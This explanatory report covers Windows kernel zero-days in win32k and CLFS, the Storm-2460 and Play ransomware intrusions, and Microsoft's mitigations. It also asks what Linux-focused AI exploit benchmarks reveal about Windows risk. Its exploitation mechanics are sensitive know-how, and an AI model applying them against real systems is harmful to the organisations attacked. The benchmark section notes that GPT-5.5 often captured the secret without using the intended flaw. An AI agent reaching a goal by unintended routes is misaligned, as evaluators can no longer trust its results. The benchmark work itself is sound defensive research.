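# Windows kernel zero-days and what Linux-based AI exploit benchmarks say about them

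## Kernels, privilege escalation and zero-days

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the machine. Criminals and spies have repeatedly attacked the Windows kernel through flaws that Microsoft had not yet patched, in components such as win32k, which handles windows, input and graphics, and the Common Log File System (CLFS), a logging service. Researchers now test whether AI agents can write such attacks, but almost entirely on Linux. All 193 kernel tasks in *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) come from Linux. Jang, Lee and colleagues introduced KEX-bench in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (September 2026). To their knowledge, it is the first kernel exploit benchmark to cover both Windows and Linux. People judging the risk to Windows machines therefore have mostly Linux scores to use, and need to know how far those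 scores apply to Windows.

### User mode, kernel mode and the most powerful accounts

A processor running Windows switches between user mode and kernel mode. Applications run in user mode, where each one gets a private range of memory addresses, as Microsoft explains in *User mode and kernel mode*. One application cannot alter another's data, and if it crashes, the rest of the system keeps running. The core of the operating system runs in kernel mode, as do many drivers, which operate devices or supply low-level services. All kernel-mode code shares a single range of addresses. A kernel-mode driver that writes to the wrong address can damage data belonging to the operating system or another driver, and one that crashes brings down the whole machine. This lack of isolation makes drivers attractive to attackers, because a mistake in an obscure driver can expose the same memory as a mistake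 in the core of the kernel.

Accounts are separate from modes. The kernel decides what each account may do, and an ordinary user's account may do fairly little. The most powerful account on a Windows machine is SYSTEM, which Windows uses for its own services. According to Microsoft's *LocalSystem Account*, SYSTEM has access to most objects on the system and acts as the computer itself on the network. The Linux counterpart is root. According to the Linux manual page *capabilities(7)*, root's processes bypass all kernel permission checks in the traditional Unix scheme.

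Those permissions are stored as data in the kernel's memory, so an attacker who can change that memory in a controlled way can give an ordinary program the rights of SYSTEM or root. Local privilege escalation means going from an ordinary account on a machine to full control of it. It is "local" because the attacker must already be able to run code on the machine.

### What intruders do with full control

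Intruders usually start with limited privileges. If an employee opens a malicious attachment, for example, the attacker's program runs with that employee's rights. MITRE's *Exploitation for Privilege Escalation* (2017), an entry in the American non-profit's catalogue of attack techniques, describes exploiting a software flaw as a step that may be necessary when proper configuration has limited the other ways to gain higher privileges. Kernel exploits may therefore matter most against organisations with good basic security.

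Full control lets an intruder disable or evade security software that would otherwise detect the rest of the attack. MITRE, for example, lists the BlackByte 2.0 ransomware as exploiting a flaw in the RTCore64.sys driver to gain privileges and evade defences. Full control also gives the intruder access to the memory where Windows keeps login credentials, which can be used to reach other machines. Ransomware crews want as many machines as possible, because a company that loses one laptop has little reason to pay.

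Microsoft's *Exploitation of CLFS zero-day leads to ransomware activity* (2025) describes attacks that year by a group the company tracks as Storm-2460. The targets included American IT and real estate firms, a Spanish software company and organisations in Venezuelan finance and Saudi retail. Microsoft could not establish how the group first got in. Once inside, the attackers installed the PipeMagic malware and used it to launch an exploit for CVE-2025-29824, a flaw in the CLFS driver (a CVE number is the public identifier of a flaw). The exploit let them inject code into processes running as SYSTEM. Next, they copied the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins, and extracted credentials from it. They then encrypted files and ran commands that disabled Windows recovery, deleted the backup catalogue and cleared an event log.

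Microsoft adds that ransomware groups value such exploits because the groups often start with cheap, weak access obtained by somebody else, such as a distributor of common malware. Privilege escalation gives them enough access to deploy ransomware across a whole network.

### Zero-days, n-days and patch day

Exploiting a flaw "in the wild" means using it against real victims rather than demonstrating it in a laboratory or at a contest. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) define a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploited in the wild before a patch was publicly available. Their team at Google counted 90 zero-days for 2025, of which 39 were in desktop or mobile operating systems. The team attributed nine of the 90 to groups that were certainly or probably after money. These counts include only zero-days that were detected and disclosed, so the true numbers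 are presumably higher.

An n-day is a flaw that has a public patch but can still be exploited on machines that have not installed it. CVE-2025-29824 became an n-day on April 8, 2025, when Microsoft released the first fix. SC Media's *Addressed Windows CLFS zero-day exploited in ransomware intrusions* identifies the fix as part of that month's Patch Tuesday, Microsoft's regular release of security updates. The day after the fix, CSA Singapore's *Zero-Day Vulnerability in Microsoft Windows Common Log File System (CLFS) Driver* (2025) told users to update immediately. NCSC Ireland's *Critical Vulnerability in CLFS* marks the flaw as used by ransomware operators and listed in the KEV catalog, the American cybersecurity agency CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

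A patch also helps attackers, because a skilled person can compare the old and new versions of a driver to work out what Microsoft changed and hence where the mistake was. Many attackers do not need to do this, because somebody else publishes a tool. MITRE records that the espionage group Whitefly used an open-source tool to exploit a known Windows flaw on unpatched computers. The time available for patching also seems to be getting shorter. Charrier and colleagues, writing about Chinese espionage groups, describe a shrinking gap between the disclosure of an n-day and its widespread exploitation.

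All the flaws in KEX-bench are now n-days, including CVE-2025-29824, which is one of the Windows tasks. An agent that solves such a task has shown that it can exploit a flaw somebody else found and described. A benchmark of this design does not test whether an agent can find an unknown flaw.

### Four kinds of mistake

Most of these flaws are memory errors. Kernels are written largely in C and similar languages, which require the programmer to allocate memory, stay within its bounds and free it at the right time. Four types of memory error recur in both the attacks and the benchmarks.

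- Use-after-free: the program releases a piece of memory and later uses it again, although, as MITRE's *CWE-416* explains, the memory may by then belong to something else.
- Out-of-bounds write: the program writes past the end, or before the beginning, of the memory set aside for the data, in the definition of MITRE's *CWE-787*.
- Race condition: a piece of code needs something to itself for a moment, but MITRE's *CWE-362* describes a timing window in which other code can change it.
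- Untrusted pointer dereference: the program accepts a number from an untrusted source and uses it as a memory address, which in a kernel, MITRE's *CWE-822* notes, can happen when an ordinary program passes the number in through a system call.

The types overlap. A race condition, for example, often leads to a use-after-free, because one part of the program frees memory while another is still using it. Charrier and colleagues put memory-safety errors, chiefly use-after-free and out-of-bounds write, at roughly 35% of zero-days in 2025.

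### From a flaw to full privileges

People often say that somebody "exploited" a kernel flaw when they mean one of four different achievements: reaching the flaw, crashing the kernel, obtaining an exploit primitive, or gaining full privileges.

Suppose a driver for a label printer lets any program open a print job, ask for its status or cancel it. The driver keeps a record of each job in kernel memory and releases that memory when the job is cancelled. But if a status request arrives at the same instant, the race condition leads to a use-after-free, in which the driver keeps using the released record and finally writes a page count to an address that it reads from the record.

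An attacker's program, running from an ordinary account, has to make the driver execute the faulty code. This can fail because the driver is absent from the machine, because it accepts requests only from administrators, or because the two requests never coincide. Even a successful attempt may go unnoticed, since the freed memory often still holds the old record and the driver appears to work normally.

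The machine crashes when another part of the kernel has reused the memory in the meantime. The driver reads a meaningless number, treats it as an address and tries to write there. A crash is good evidence that the flaw is real, and it is often how a researcher first notices one. An intruder gains very little from a crash, because the machine restarts, the foothold may disappear and the owner may investigate, so a finished exploit normally avoids causing one.

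An exploit primitive is one controlled effect obtained from a flaw. In the example, the intruder has to place chosen data in the released memory at exactly the right moment. The driver then writes a value chosen by the intruder to an address chosen by the intruder, which Jang and colleagues call an arbitrary address write. Other primitives in their benchmark include leaking a kernel address and redirecting the processor to a chosen instruction. Much of the difficulty lies in getting from a crash to a primitive. Wang and colleagues give several reasons: everything running on the machine shares the kernel's pool of memory, so its layout is hard to predict; the attacker cannot fully control the timing of a race; and a crashed kernel leaves little information about what went wrong. Jang and colleagues found that AI agents, too, often got no further than a crash.

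To gain full privileges, the intruder must also decide what to overwrite, such as the record of their own program's rights, and know where it is in memory. Modern kernels make this harder by loading at a random address at each boot, a defence called KASLR, so an exploit may first need a way to learn addresses. If the exploit succeeds, the machine keeps running and the program has SYSTEM rights.

An exploit can fail even when the vulnerability is present. The Storm-2460 exploit relied on getting kernel addresses from Windows. Windows 11 version 24H2 stopped giving ordinary users the information it needed, and Microsoft reports that the exploit did not work on that version, even if the vulnerable code was present.

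### What an AI exploit benchmark consists of

A benchmark of this kind gives an AI agent a vulnerable machine, a goal and a limit on time or tool calls, then automatically checks whether the agent has reached the goal. The agent is a language model inside a program that lets it use tools to write code, run it, read the error messages and try again. The machine is usually virtual and isolated from the outside world, and the agent can crash and reset it repeatedly within the limit. Jang and colleagues allow 200 tool calls for a Linux task and 300 for a Windows task. Wang and colleagues set a two-hour limit in their main experiments.

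Each benchmark's automatic check determines which of the four achievements its score measures. KEX-bench tests for primitives by picking a new kernel address and a new value for each Windows task, and the agent passes only if its code writes that value to that address. A crash or the agent's own claim of success does not count. ExploitGym's kernel tasks require full privileges, because the agent can read a secret string on the machine only after breaking out of its restricted account and sandbox. A second AI agent then reviews the run to see whether the first one used the intended flaw. This review is needed because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 obtained the secret in 210 tasks but used the intended flaw in only 120. Those figures cover all of ExploitGym, including its browser and application tasks.

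The agent's starting material matters about as much as its goal. ExploitGym supplies an input that already triggers the flaw, so the agent starts roughly at the crash. KEX-bench runs every task in two versions. In one, the agent gets a description of the flaw and the patch. In the other, it also gets a reference proof of concept (PoC) to build on. Scores based on different starting material are not comparable, even if both are labelled "kernel exploitation".

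Most results are reported as pass@1, the share of tasks that an agent solves in one run at each. The agent may submit many attempts within that run, and needs only one to succeed. Pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k separate runs, and it can be much higher. When Jang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 five more times on the 25 Linux tasks, with a reference PoC, it solved an average of 40.8% of them per run and 21 of them at least once. An attacker who can practise on a copy of the target's software is closer to pass@5, since a failed run wastes only money and time, but may get only one try on the victim's own machine.

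## Why win32k and the Common Log File System keep being exploited

Attackers could look for flaws in any of the many Windows drivers, but they keep returning to win32k and the Common Log File System. Any ordinary program can send complicated requests to them, and their old designs, chosen largely for speed, lead programmers to repeat the same mistakes. Microsoft can patch an individual flaw within weeks, but it cannot easily change the designs because so much software depends on them.

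### Graphics code inside the kernel

win32k draws windows, menus and text, and passes keystrokes and mouse clicks to the right program. Almost every program with a window needs these services, so Windows lets ordinary accounts call hundreds of win32k functions without special rights. Early versions of Windows NT, from which today's Windows descends, ran most of this code in a separate user-mode process. Sending every drawing request to another process was slow, and in 1996 Microsoft moved the code into the kernel with Windows NT 4.0. Since then, a mistake in the code for a menu or a scroll bar has been a mistake in the kernel.

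A program decides much of how its own windows behave, such as what happens when a user opens a menu. win32k therefore often has to pause partway through a task in the kernel, run some of the program's code in user mode, and resume when that code finishes. Programmers call this a callback. During the pause the program can do almost anything, including destroying the menu that win32k was about to draw. When win32k resumes, it has to recheck everything it had checked before. If it misses one thing, it may go on using memory that no longer holds the menu, which is a use-after-free. win32k makes callbacks in many places, and its programmers have to handle every one correctly.

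CVE-2021-40449 is a typical case. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found it in attacks on Windows servers in late August and early September 2021. When a program asks win32k to reset a drawing surface, win32k calls back into the program partway through. The exploit used that callback to reset the same surface again, which freed memory that the first request kept using. Kaspersky named the attackers' malware MysterySnail and linked it to Chinese-speaking spies, whose targets included IT companies, defence contractors and diplomats. Microsoft patched the flaw in October 2021.

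CVE-2022-21882, which Microsoft patched in January 2022, shows how hard it is to remove this kind of mistake for good. win32k sometimes calls back into a program to have it allocate extra memory for a window and return the address. The exploit used this callback to change the window's settings, so that win32k treated the returned value as an offset into kernel memory. Microsoft had already patched the same technique in February 2021, as CVE-2021-1732, after an espionage group used it. But that fix checked for the changed setting in only one of the places where win32k makes the callback, and the later exploit used another.

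Attackers were able to use CVE-2025-24983 for much longer. ESET first saw an exploit for it in March 2023, according to the statement quoted in The Stack's *Patch Tuesday Windows kernel bug exploited in the wild for two years*. Microsoft patched it in March 2025. The flaw is another use-after-free, and a successful attacker could gain SYSTEM privileges, according to Microsoft's advisory, quoted in SecurityWeek (2025). The exploit targeted Windows 8.1 and Windows Server 2012 R2. Millions of people still used them, Krebs on Security (2025) notes, although security support had ended more than a year earlier. The flaw also affected Windows Server 2016, which Microsoft still supported, but not Windows 11. It was in CISA's KEV catalog on the day of the patch, along with five other flaws that attackers were already exploiting, according to Rapid7's *Patch Tuesday March 2025* (2025).

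### Log files made of kernel memory

CLFS keeps logs that programs can use to recover if, say, the power fails halfway through an operation. Windows itself depends on CLFS. *Security mitigation for the Common Log Filesystem (CLFS)*, a post on Microsoft's security blog (bjackson2115, 2024), describes how CLFS supports the kernel's transaction features, which let a program make several changes to files or settings as one all-or-nothing step. Microsoft also offers CLFS to any application that wants to store log records, so an ordinary program can create, open and write to a log, and each time the CLFS driver does the work in the kernel.

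The Common Log File System (CLFS) is only a logging service, but its driver runs in the kernel with full control of the machine. Rapid7's *Patch Tuesday and the Enduring Challenge of Windows' Backwards Compatibility* (2026) attributes this to age, since high performance was harder to get in user mode when Microsoft designed CLFS than it is today. Microsoft has for years advised developers against using the file transactions built on CLFS, but Windows Update and other essential functions still rely on them, so Rapid7 expects the driver to stay.

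A log consists of a base log file, which describes the log, and containers, which hold the records. Microsoft has not documented the base file's format, but researchers have worked it out. Kaspersky's *Windows CLFS and five exploits used by ransomware operators* (December 2023) gives the fullest public account of the format's flaws. The base file is more or less a copy of structures from kernel memory, including fields for memory addresses. The driver reads these structures from disk and works on them in place to avoid copying data. A more cautious design would read a simple file format, check each value and then build new structures in memory. With CLFS, anyone who can edit the base file can change structures that the kernel uses directly, and the user who creates a log can edit that file with ordinary file functions.

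Kaspersky lists several features that make this worse:

- The structures refer to one another by relative offsets ("so many bytes from the start of the block"). An attacker who changes the offsets can make two structures overlap, so that a change to one also alters the other.
- The file contains two sets of offsets leading to the same structures, and different parts of the driver use different sets.
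- The driver goes back through the offsets every time it needs something, so an offset that goes wrong after the first check can still do damage.
- The structure describing a container has a field for the kernel address of an object. The driver is supposed to fill this in itself. If an attacker can get it to accept a forged structure, it will use the attacker's address.

CVE-2023-28252 shows how an attacker can combine these. Kaspersky's *Nokoyawa ransomware attacks with Windows zero-day* (2023) describes it as an out-of-bounds write. A base file has six blocks, and the driver keeps a list with one entry for each. A doctored file can make the driver read past the end of the list, use whatever is there as an address, and add to the numbers stored at that address. Slightly increasing a number is a weak exploit primitive, but the attackers used it to corrupt a second log in memory. The driver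 then accepted a forged structure as real, which let the attackers read and write kernel memory.

In the same analysis, Kaspersky suggested why nobody had reported the flaw earlier. It believed that fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watching for crashes, could have found the flaw easily. However, the CLFS driver catches many of its own errors and keeps running. Researchers' fuzzing tools may well have triggered the flaw many times without detecting it, because the machine did not crash.

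Counts of CLFS flaws are hard to reconcile. Microsoft (bjackson2115) counted 24 in the five years to August 2024. Kaspersky found more than 30 patched since 2018. Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable, quoted in CyberScoop's *Microsoft patches zero-day actively exploited in string of ransomware attacks*, counted 32 between 2022 and April 2025, six of them exploited in the wild. Nineteen of Microsoft's 24 flaws arose because the driver did not properly validate data from a log, so about four in five came from the decision to parse such a complicated format in the kernel.

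### The record since 2021

Attackers have exploited all of the following flaws in the wild.

| Patch released | Flaw | Type | Found or reported by | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **win32k** | | | | |
| February 2021 | CVE-2021-1732 | Out-of-bounds write through a callback | DBAPPSecurity | Bitter, an espionage group |
| October 2021 | CVE-2021-40449 | Use-after-free through a callback | Kaspersky | Chinese-speaking spies (MysterySnail) |
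| January 2022 | CVE-2022-21882 | Out-of-bounds write through a callback | RyeLv, a security researcher | Not named |
| May 2023 | CVE-2023-29336 | Use-after-free | Avast | Not named |
| March 2025 | CVE-2025-24983 | Use-after-free that depends on a race condition | ESET | Attackers with the PipeMagic malware |
| **CLFS** | | | | |
| April 2022 | CVE-2022-24521 | Mishandled log data | US National Security Agency, CrowdStrike | Ransomware operators |
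| September 2022 | CVE-2022-37969 | Out-of-bounds write from unchecked log data | DBAPPSecurity, Mandiant, CrowdStrike, Zscaler | Ransomware operators |
| February 2023 | CVE-2023-23376 | Unchecked log data | Microsoft | Ransomware operators |
| April 2023 | CVE-2023-28252 | Out-of-bounds write from unchecked log data | Kaspersky, Mandiant, DBAPPSecurity | Nokoyawa ransomware attackers |
| December 2024 | CVE-2024-49138 | Out-of-bounds write | CrowdStrike | Not named |
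| April 2025 | CVE-2025-29824 | Use-after-free that depends on a race condition | Microsoft | Storm-2460; attackers linked to Play ransomware |
| May 2025 | CVE-2025-32701, CVE-2025-32706 | Use-after-free; unchecked input | Microsoft; Google and CrowdStrike | Not named |

The known users of the 2021 win32k flaws were spies, while those of the CLFS flaws were after ransoms. Kaspersky no longer found win32k zero-days surprising, given how well attackers knew the component's design problems, but it had never before seen so many CLFS exploits in active use. CLFS exploits probably appeal to ransomware crews partly because they work on a wide range of machines, and a gang that buys access to whatever companies it can get will encounter many kinds. According to Vumetric's *Windows zero-day vulnerability exploited in ransomware attacks* (2023), CVE-2023-28252 affected every supported server and desktop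 version of Windows, whereas the win32k exploit that ESET found was useful only on two old versions.

CISA added CVE-2023-28252 to its KEV catalog the day it was patched and gave federal agencies three weeks to secure their systems, Vumetric reports. It was the second CLFS zero-day in two months. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys and reports software flaws, suspected that the February fix for the first was inadequate and that attackers had found a way around it (Krebs on Security, 2023). Kaspersky's later study treats the two as separate flaws. Either way, patching one unchecked value did little to fix the others.

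### Storm-2460 in April 2025

The best-documented case is Storm-2460's use of CVE-2025-29824. Storm-2460 is Microsoft's provisional name for a group it describes as financially motivated. BleepingComputer identifies the group as RansomEXX, a gang that began as Defray in 2018 and took its present name in 2020. RansomEXX's victims include the hardware maker GIGABYTE, Brazil's court system and the Texas Department of Transportation.

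The few targets Microsoft knew of ranged from American real estate firms to Saudi retailers. Given that odd mix of sectors and countries, the attackers seem to have taken whatever access was available rather than chosen victims for a particular purpose, though that is a guess.

Microsoft first saw the attackers' activity after they had already got in. In several cases they used certutil, a Windows tool for managing security certificates, to download an MSBuild project file from a legitimate website that had been hacked. MSBuild, Microsoft's tool for building software, can run code contained in a project, so the attackers' code ran inside a trusted Microsoft program, where it decrypted and started PipeMagic. Microsoft later reported that the code that loaded PipeMagic was a modified copy of an open-source ChatGPT desktop application.

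PipeMagic is a backdoor, a program that gives attackers continuing remote control of a machine. Its core receives modules, stores them in memory and runs them as instructed. Microsoft found that a separate module handled even the communication with the attackers' server. This modular design lets attackers add a capability or an exploit without replacing the malware. The name comes from named pipes, a standard Windows channel between programs, which PipeMagic uses to receive some of its modules.

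The attackers then launched the CLFS exploit in memory from dllhost.exe, an ordinary Windows process. Once the exploit had the kernel addresses it needed, it corrupted kernel memory to overwrite its own process's token, the kernel's record of what a process may do, and enable every privilege. These privileges let the attackers inject code into winlogon.exe, which handles logins and runs as SYSTEM. From there, they used ProcDump, a Microsoft diagnostic tool, to copy the memory of LSASS and steal credentials from it.

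The attackers then deployed ransomware, which chose a random extension for each machine, added it to the names of the encrypted files, and left a ransom note. They also ran the commands described earlier to hinder recovery and logging. By this stage they had used at least four of Microsoft's own programs, so looking only for unfamiliar programs would have missed much of the attack. This helps explain why Microsoft published the exact commands and file paths for defenders to search for.

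How the attackers got in is unknown, and Microsoft did not identify who wrote the exploit. Microsoft also failed to obtain a sample of the ransomware, so the connection to RansomEXX rests on other evidence, including a dark-web address in the ransom notes that Microsoft lists under that gang's name.

A second group had an exploit for the same flaw before the patch. Symantec's *Ransomware Attackers Leveraged Privilege Escalation Zero-day* describes an attempted attack on an American organisation by people linked to Play, a ransomware operation active since at least June 2022. They may have entered through a Cisco firewall. After moving to a Windows machine, they installed Grixba, an information-stealing program associated with Play. They listed the computers on the network and used the CLFS exploit to copy the parts of the Windows registry that hold password data and create an administrator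 account. They did not deploy ransomware. Unlike Storm-2460, these attackers ran the exploit from files on disk.

### PipeMagic and the supply of exploits

PipeMagic was more than two years old by then. Kaspersky's *Evolution of the PipeMagic backdoor* traces it to December 2022, when the company found it in a RansomEXX campaign against industrial firms in Southeast Asia. Those attackers got in through a well-known Windows flaw from 2017 and hid PipeMagic's loader in a modified copy of Rufus, a free tool for formatting USB drives.

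In February 2023, Kaspersky detected attempts to exploit CVE-2023-28252 on Windows servers at small and medium-sized businesses in the Middle East and North America. The attackers tried to deploy Nokoyawa, a ransomware strain first seen a year earlier. According to TechTarget's *Nokoyawa ransomware exploits Windows CLFS zero-day*, Nokoyawa may be linked to the Hive gang. In some of the same group's other attacks, Kaspersky found that the PipeMagic backdoor had infected victims' machines before the CLFS exploit ran. An MSBuild script had launched PipeMagic, much as in the Storm-2460 attacks two years later. ESET first saw the win32k exploit in March 2023, also on machines with PipeMagic. The same backdoor had thus appeared alongside exploits for two unrelated parts of the Windows kernel within about two months.

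PipeMagic reappeared in the Middle East in the autumn of 2024, inside a fake ChatGPT application that showed only a blank screen. In January 2025 Kaspersky detected infections in Brazil and the Middle East. The malware in those infections connected to the same server address that Microsoft later found in its Storm-2460 sample, and the attackers, like Storm-2460, copied LSASS memory with a renamed ProcDump.

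This history has at least two possible explanations. A single crew with its own talented developer may have worked with different ransomware brands over the years. Ransomware makers often rent out their products, so the same people could have switched from Nokoyawa to RansomEXX. Alternatively, a developer or broker may have supplied exploits to several crews. Kaspersky leans towards outside suppliers. From June 2022, it found five different CLFS exploits in attacks on retailers, energy companies, manufacturers, healthcare providers and software developers, and judged from their similarity that one person or team had probably written them all. It concluded that criminal groups now had the resources to acquire zero-day exploits, and that some developers were willing to keep producing them for these groups.

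The Play case is the best evidence for a supplier. Symantec says only that several groups may have had the exploit, or similar ones, before the patch. The file paths are stronger evidence. Microsoft and Symantec both recorded the exploit creating a log file called PDUDrv.blf in a folder called SkyPDF. Two developers are unlikely to have chosen those names independently, so the two groups probably had versions of one exploit, even though they ran it differently. They might have shared it, or one might have stolen it from the other, and none of the three companies identifies a seller or a payment. A common supplier still seems the most likely explanation.

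Symantec calls zero-days rare in ransomware attacks, though it had earlier found signs that attackers linked to a third operation, Black Basta, used another Windows privilege escalation flaw before Microsoft patched it in March 2024. Plenty of criminals could already break into companies. If a handful of exploit writers served several gangs, the scarce skill was writing kernel exploits, and an easier way to produce them would matter more to these gangs than an easier way to send malicious emails.

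### Microsoft's structural fixes

Microsoft decided to make the CLFS driver reject any log altered by anything other than the driver, instead of fixing unchecked values one at a time. bjackson2115 announced the change in August 2024. The driver now attaches authentication codes to each log, calculated from the log's contents and a secret key that only SYSTEM and administrators can read. When a program opens a log, the driver recalculates the codes and refuses to continue if they do not match. An intruder with an ordinary account can still edit the file but cannot produce the right codes without the key, and anyone who can read the key already controls the machine.

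With this change, writing a log record takes about twice as long on average. Logs can be up to 4 GB, and recalculating a code over the whole file after every small change would be impractical, so the driver arranges the codes in a tree and recalculates only the branch that covers the changed part. Administrators must re-authenticate any log they move from one machine to another. In February 2026 Microsoft (2025) updated its guidance to warn that the driver must read an entire log before opening it, which increases disk activity when users log on or shut down.

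Microsoft was slow to deploy the codes, presumably for these reasons. According to Microsoft, they arrived with updates from October 28, 2025, for Windows 11 version 25H2 and Windows Server 2025. On an existing machine, the driver spends the first 90 days in a learning mode, in which it opens logs without valid codes and adds codes where they are missing. After that, it refuses logs without valid codes. The earliest of these machines would have gained protection in late January 2026, about 17 months after the announcement. The guidance does not cover Windows 10 or older versions of Windows 11.

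Authentication codes also only detect tampering with a file. They do not prevent mistakes the driver makes when handling a genuine file, such as CVE-2025-29824. According to Symantec, the exploit closed a log and sent the driver another request about it at almost the same moment. If the timing was right, the driver freed its record of the open log and then used that record to handle the second request. This does not require a tampered file, so authentication codes would probably not have prevented the Storm-2460 attacks.

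A change unrelated to CLFS stopped that exploit on newer machines. Windows 11 version 24H2 no longer gives ordinary users the kernel addresses that the exploit relied on. Kaspersky found that the Nokoyawa attackers got addresses through the same Windows function in 2023, and it had already seen the technique in the MysterySnail attacks on win32k. The change therefore removed a step that exploits for both components had shared since at least 2021. Attackers can look for other sources of addresses, but each one takes extra work.

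Microsoft has tried to reduce the number of programs that can reach win32k. Since Windows 8, a program has been able to give up its access to win32k entirely. Web browsers do this for the sandboxed processes that handle web pages, which have little need to draw windows themselves. An attacker who takes over such a process through a malicious page can no longer use a win32k flaw to escape the sandbox. This helps against spies who attack through browsers, but it doesn't protect against someone like Storm-2460, who can already run ordinary programs on the machine. Those programs can still call win32k because they need it to draw windows.

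Microsoft has also begun to rewrite parts of win32k in Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors by design. It started with the code that calculates the shapes of regions on the screen, and included this in test versions of Windows in 2023. The Rust work came too late to explain why modern Windows escaped CVE-2025-24983, although Rapid7 hoped it might. ESET found the flaw only in versions older than Windows 10 build 1809, which Microsoft released in 2018, five years before any Rust appeared in the Windows kernel. Some earlier change must have removed it. So far Rust has replaced only a small part of win32k's C and C++ code.

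### Whether exploitation fell

Exploitation of both components seems to have fallen, but it isn't clear that these fixes are the reason. Attackers used two CLFS zero-days in 2022, two in 2023, one in 2024 and three in April and May 2025. Rapid7's month-by-month review of 2025 mentions no CLFS flaws after May and no win32k flaws after March. The authentication codes came out at the end of October, so they cannot have caused a lull that began in June. The numbers are small enough that chance could explain the lull. So could the loss of easy access to kernel addresses on newer machines, or the attention that Storm-2460 drew to CLFS.

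Attackers kept gaining privileges through other parts of Windows. Rapid7 lists an exploited flaw in a fax modem driver in October 2025, one in the core of the kernel in November, and one in December in the driver that makes cloud files appear as local ones. Microsoft removed the modem driver, which a now-defunct company wrote almost 30 years earlier, but it can hardly remove win32k or CLFS.

The releases of early 2026 and of that autumn continue the pattern. In both January and February, attackers exploited flaws in the Desktop Window Manager, which combines windows into the picture on the screen. Zero Day Initiative took this as a sign that the first patch was incomplete (*The February 2026 Security Update Review*, 2026), as Childs had suspected with CLFS three years before. Another flaw exploited in February, in Remote Desktop Services, also gave attackers SYSTEM privileges, according to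 Petri's *Microsoft February 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026). In March, Microsoft patched two publicly known zero-days, but BeyondMachines' *Microsoft March 2026 Patch Fixes 79 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports no exploitation of either.

In September, attackers were exploiting two more privilege escalation flaws (Kapko, 2026, *Microsoft discloses two actively exploited zero-days among 974 vulnerabilities*). One was in the Windows Update Stack and the other in Advanced Local Procedure Call, which Windows programs use to send one another messages. October's exploited flaw let attackers bypass a Windows security feature (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*). November's was in the Outlook email program, and CISA added it to the KEV catalog soon after the patch (Otto, 2026, *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch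 Tuesday*). Judging 2026 as a whole would also require looking at the releases from April to August.

The three autumn releases fixed almost 3,500 flaws, partly because Microsoft now uses AI to find them. Attackers had exploited only four before the patches came out, but Childs, whom Otto quotes, warns against taking the low number as a decline in attacks. He thinks AI is better at working backwards from a patch than at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software whose source code is secret, so attackers may be moving from zero-days to n-days.

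## Which platforms and routes attackers use to gain privileges

Windows is probably the most attacked desktop system, and the best-documented kernel exploits used by ransomware groups all target it. Linux, though, runs a large share of servers and cloud hosts, and every Android phone has a Linux-based kernel. Attackers have exploited kernel flaws on both Linux servers and Android phones. Attackers can also take full control of a Windows machine without a kernel exploit, as ransomware groups have done in 2026.

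### Zero-days in 2025

Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days for 2025, of which 39 were in operating systems. Fifteen of those were in mobile systems, which leaves 24 in desktop systems, up from 16 in 2023 and 22 in 2024 by the same subtraction. Browsers made up less than 10% of the 2025 total, far below their share in 2021 and 2022.

Windows very probably accounted for most of the 24, though macOS and Linux are desktop systems too. Tenable's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday 2025 Year in Review* also counts 24 exploited zero-days among the flaws Microsoft patched that year, but the match is a coincidence because Tenable's count covers all Microsoft products. The KEV catalog also suggests that Windows was the largest source. CISA added 39 Microsoft flaws, nine Apple flaws and seven Linux kernel flaws to it in 2025, according to heise online's *CISA catalog of attacked vulnerabilities grew by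 20 percent in 2025*. The Microsoft total includes flaws in server and office software, so comparing 39 with seven exaggerates the gap between Windows and Linux.

Few of the 90 zero-days have a known link to ransomware. Charrier and colleagues tie nine of them to money-seeking groups, compared with five in 2024 and ten in 2023. Only two of the nine were used in operations that ended in ransomware, and one of those two is presumably the CLFS flaw that Storm-2460 used. Some of the other money-seeking attackers did not need to take over a Windows machine. In one large campaign, extortionists who claimed a connection with the CL0P gang emailed companies saying they had stolen sensitive data from Oracle E-Business Suite, which is software for running finances and other operations.

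Business software and appliances accounted for a record 43 of the 90 zero-days, including 21 in security and networking products such as firewalls. Attackers could often exploit such products by injecting a command, which requires no memory error. This is one reason memory errors made up only about 35% of the total. But use-after-free flaws, which are memory errors, remained a leading way into browsers and kernels, so benchmarks built on memory errors test a kind of flaw that attackers use against kernels.

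### What the count leaves out

The count covers only detected attacks, and detection is uneven. Many companies run security software on their Windows machines that records suspicious behaviour and reports it to the vendor. Firms with this access, such as Microsoft, Kaspersky and ESET, found many of the win32k and CLFS zero-days. Most routers, firewalls and other devices at the edge of a network cannot run such software, so Charrier and colleagues think their count of 14 zero-days in these devices is too low. Linux servers are probably monitored less closely than Windows machines but more closely than edge devices. Windows may therefore lead these counts partly because it is monitored more closely.

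The figures also count individual flaws, and a single attack may need several. One attack on Android devices combined flaws in the Chrome browser, graphics chip software and the Linux kernel's timers. Charrier and colleagues say that chains of three or more flaws inflated the mobile figure for 2025, and that researchers recovered more complete chains than in the past. The rise from nine mobile zero-days in 2024 to 15 in 2025 therefore doesn't mean that attacks on phones grew by two thirds.

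N-days are missing altogether. This probably matters most for Linux servers, where several of the known attacks used flaws that were years old.

### Linux on servers and cloud hosts

The clearest link between ransomware and the Linux kernel is CVE-2024-1086, a use-after-free in netfilter, the part of the kernel that filters network traffic. Cardillo, Serper and Sahu (2024), of the security company CrowdStrike, write in *Active Exploitation Observed for Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (CVE-2024-1086)* that nobody had evidence of attacks when the flaw became public on January 31, 2024. They later saw attackers targeting it, and CISA added it to the KEV catalog that May.

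CISA has since marked the flaw as used in ransomware campaigns, and the flag also appears in GCVE, a public vulnerability database. But CISA did not name the attackers or their victims, according to TechRadar's *US government warns Linux flaw is now being exploited for ransomware attacks*. This evidence is thin compared with Microsoft's detailed account of Storm-2460, but it does show that ransomware groups find Linux kernel exploits useful. A count of zero-days would not have included this flaw.

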